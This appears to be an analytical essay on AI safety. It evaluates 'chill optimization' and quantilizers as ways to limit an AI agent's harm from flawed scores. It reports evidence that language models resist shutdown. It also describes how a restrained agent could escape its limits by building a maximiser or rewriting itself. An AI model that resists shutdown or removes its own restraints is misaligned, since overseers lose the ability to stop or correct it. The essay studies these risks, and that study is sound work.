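Neth proposes "chill optimization", in which people build the best score they can, let the agent optimise it, and stop the agent when true value starts to fall. Then they try to build a better score and start again. They need only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. He doesn't promise that this leads to the best state, or even to an improvement, since true value might fall from the first step.

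He raises several objections to it himself. People may not notice a fall in something they can't measure, and the effects may arrive late. In his example of happiness and beauty, people who stop the agent when beauty has fallen from 3 to 2 are back at their starting value of 6. If they notice only when beauty has fallen to 1, their value has dropped to 5.17. They may also misread the cause. A natural disaster could lower true value while the agent is helping, or good luck could hide the harm it does.

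The agent must also let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks getting an agent to accept shutdown is arguably easier than finding the right score for every state of the world. That is plausible, but switching the agent off works only if the decline is gradual enough to notice and mild enough to survive. Pan's traffic agents changed their behaviour abruptly as they became more capable, and a blackout or a pandemic can do its damage before anyone reacts.

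### What weaker optimisation gives up

Weaker optimisation reduces the selection of errors but doesn't end it. In the earlier example with two standard bell curves, the top 1% of plans have an average score of 3.8 and an average true value of 1.9, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 still overrates its choice by 1.9 on average. The highest-scoring of a million plans has an average true value of 3.4. When the errors are as harmless as these, the quantilizer gives up value without gaining safety. Its defenders can reply that the designers don't know the errors are harmless, and that a limit on harm is worth some lost value.

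How much value is lost depends on the task. Picking from the top 1% of what a person might do adds only about as much selection as 6.6 yes-or-no choices. A result that a person would match only once in a hundred attempts may be good enough for a job people can already do fairly well, but probably not for a job no person could do. Marklund and colleagues also regard limits on capability as a real drawback, and call for methods that reduce risk without them. Competing developers would also be tempted to choose a smaller q or a larger λ, and theorems about a fixed setting don't protect against that.

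To reduce this drawback, MIRI describes an approach that Taylor calls targeted impact. The designers require the quantilizer to have a low impact in a restricted domain, but not necessarily overall. This helps only if they know in advance where the danger is.

### Whether the restraint would last

An agent that only wants a good enough result might get it by building a second agent that maximises the score. MIRI argues that a maximiser is a good tool for reaching a fixed standard but not for quantilizing. If people would very rarely hand a decision over to a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. For example, if the probability that people would do so is one in a million, the probability for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most one in ten thousand.

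This answer depends on what people ordinarily do, and programmers write and run optimisation software every day. If 1% of the trusted actions start a powerful optimiser, and those actions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always choose one of them. Over many choices, it could also assemble such a program from steps that each look ordinary.

Self-modification raises the same problem. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps its original goal when it rewrites itself, but their theorem doesn't cover how hard the agent pursues that goal. A successor that maximises U scores higher on U than one that holds back, so an agent that uses U to choose its own design has a reason to remove the restraint, unless the restraint also applies to that choice. Quantilizing over possible changes to itself would limit the chance that the agent does this, but the designers would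 need a trusted distribution over those changes, and human behaviour provides no examples of a quantilizer rewriting itself.

### A wider range of acceptable values

The best general argument for weaker optimisation is that it makes more scores safe to use. Under full optimisation, a score is acceptable only if the plan it ranks highest is good. In the railway example of Cross and colleagues, twenty switches give about a million states, and a single error that ranks the worst state highest is enough to ruin the result. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that starts with all the states equally likely would pick that state only about once in ten thousand attempts, and would otherwise pick from states that really are near the top.

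The same reasoning covers any small set of errors. If the evaluator misjudges plans that together have a probability of β under D, a quantilizer picks one of them with a probability of at most β/q. Designers therefore only need a score whose mistakes are rare under the trusted distribution D compared with q, and they can check this by sampling from D. With β = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the agent picks a correctly scored plan with a probability of at least 99%.

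The harm from the remaining 1% still has to be bearable, so the method needs a trusted distribution in which disasters are extremely rare. The argument also doesn't help when the score is wrong about common plans, so weaker optimisation protects people much better from an evaluator's rare mistakes than from its common ones. If people ordinarily sacrifice some honesty for approval in 5% of their actions, and the evaluator ranks those actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose one of them every time.
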